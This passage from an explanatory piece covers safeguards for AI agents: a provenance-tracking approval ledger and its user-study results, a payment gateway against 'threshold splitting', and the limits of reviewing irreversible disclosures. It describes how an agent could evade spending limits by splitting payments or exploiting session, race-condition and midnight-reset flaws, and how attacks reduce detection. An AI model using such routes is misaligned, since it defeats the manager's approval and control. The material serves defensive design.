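The researchers' remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records what each call actually did and tracks where each file came from. A new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it. Before the agent sends report.csv, the screen shows the user's restriction in the user's own words, the exact file and recipient, and the statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The approver can open the events behind that statement but must decide whether sending the file would break the restriction.

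The study of 80 volunteers mentioned earlier compared the ledger with three other approval screens:

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
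| The same facts, arranged as the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The ledger's arrangement may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the 95% interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the ledger. The ledger should help most in these cases, but 30 decisions are too few to settle whether it does.

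The ledger worked better as an automatic gate, which blocked any action that broke the user's restriction or that the ledger could not assess. In tests with two small models, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

In a separate test, the ledger detected 69 of 80 violations that arose from a sequence of steps. It detected 48 when the researchers removed the links between files, and 16 when they removed its memory of earlier steps. Attacks designed to evade it reduced detection from 69 to 60. When records were incomplete, the gate obstructed harmless tasks much more, and only 76.7% of them finished.

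Tracking origins is also difficult because a legitimate file of totals comes from the same invoice lines as the forbidden file. The ledger has to reflect that adding up the lines removes the details. If it gets this wrong, the approver sees a false statement presented as fact. The researchers have not yet tested whether people would notice.

### One large payment in small pieces

An agent can get around a spending limit in a similar way. If the studio's gateway requires the manager's approval only for payments above €500, the agent could pay a €4,000 invoice in ten payments of €400 without approval. Kodathala and colleagues call this threshold splitting. Their gateway, ASU, prevents it by limiting the number and total value of payments over a period, and it passed their tests against this attack.

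If the agent has already spent S during the period and attempts a payment of amount a, the gateway allows it only if S + a is at most the limit T. With a limit of €1,000 a day, two payments of €400 go through. A third would bring the total to €1,200, so the gateway sends it to the manager for approval.

The studio still has to keep the total correctly:

| Mistake | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
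| Each session has its own total | Spend €5,000 in five sessions |
| The gateway checks the total first and updates it later | Make several payments at once that all pass against the same old total |
| The total returns to zero at midnight | Spend €1,000 just before midnight and €1,000 just after |
| There is only a daily limit | Spend €7,000 in a week |

The gateway can avoid these problems by keeping one total for the bank account and checking and updating it in a single atomic step. It should also count the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day, and add a monthly limit. The drawback is that legitimate payments also count toward the limits, so the gateway would ask for approval of a small bill at the end of a busy day.

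A running total works for money because money adds up, but information doesn't have such an obvious measure. Ten emails that each mention one unpaid bill reveal as much as one email that lists all ten, and a limit on the number of emails would also stop ordinary correspondence. For information, tracking where it came from is more useful than a running total, despite the errors in tracking.

### What happens after the effect leaves the system

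These methods can detect or limit an effect only within systems that someone controls. Once Lindner receives the payment notice, one of its employees may forward it to a competitor. Lindner may also take an early payment as a sign that the studio has plenty of cash, and offer less generous terms next time. A dry run cannot show either consequence, because both depend on what other people decide.

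Disclosing a secret, like sending an email that someone has read, can't be undone. YoloFS can therefore ask before a program reads a sensitive file, but leave its review of file changes until later. Of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks with known outcomes in the YoloFS paper's collection, 40% caused at least some permanent loss.

The manager can therefore control only what Lindner receives, and has to judge from experience what the company might do with it. To make that judgment possible, the approval screen should show the full text of the payment notice, not just a line saying that the service will send one.
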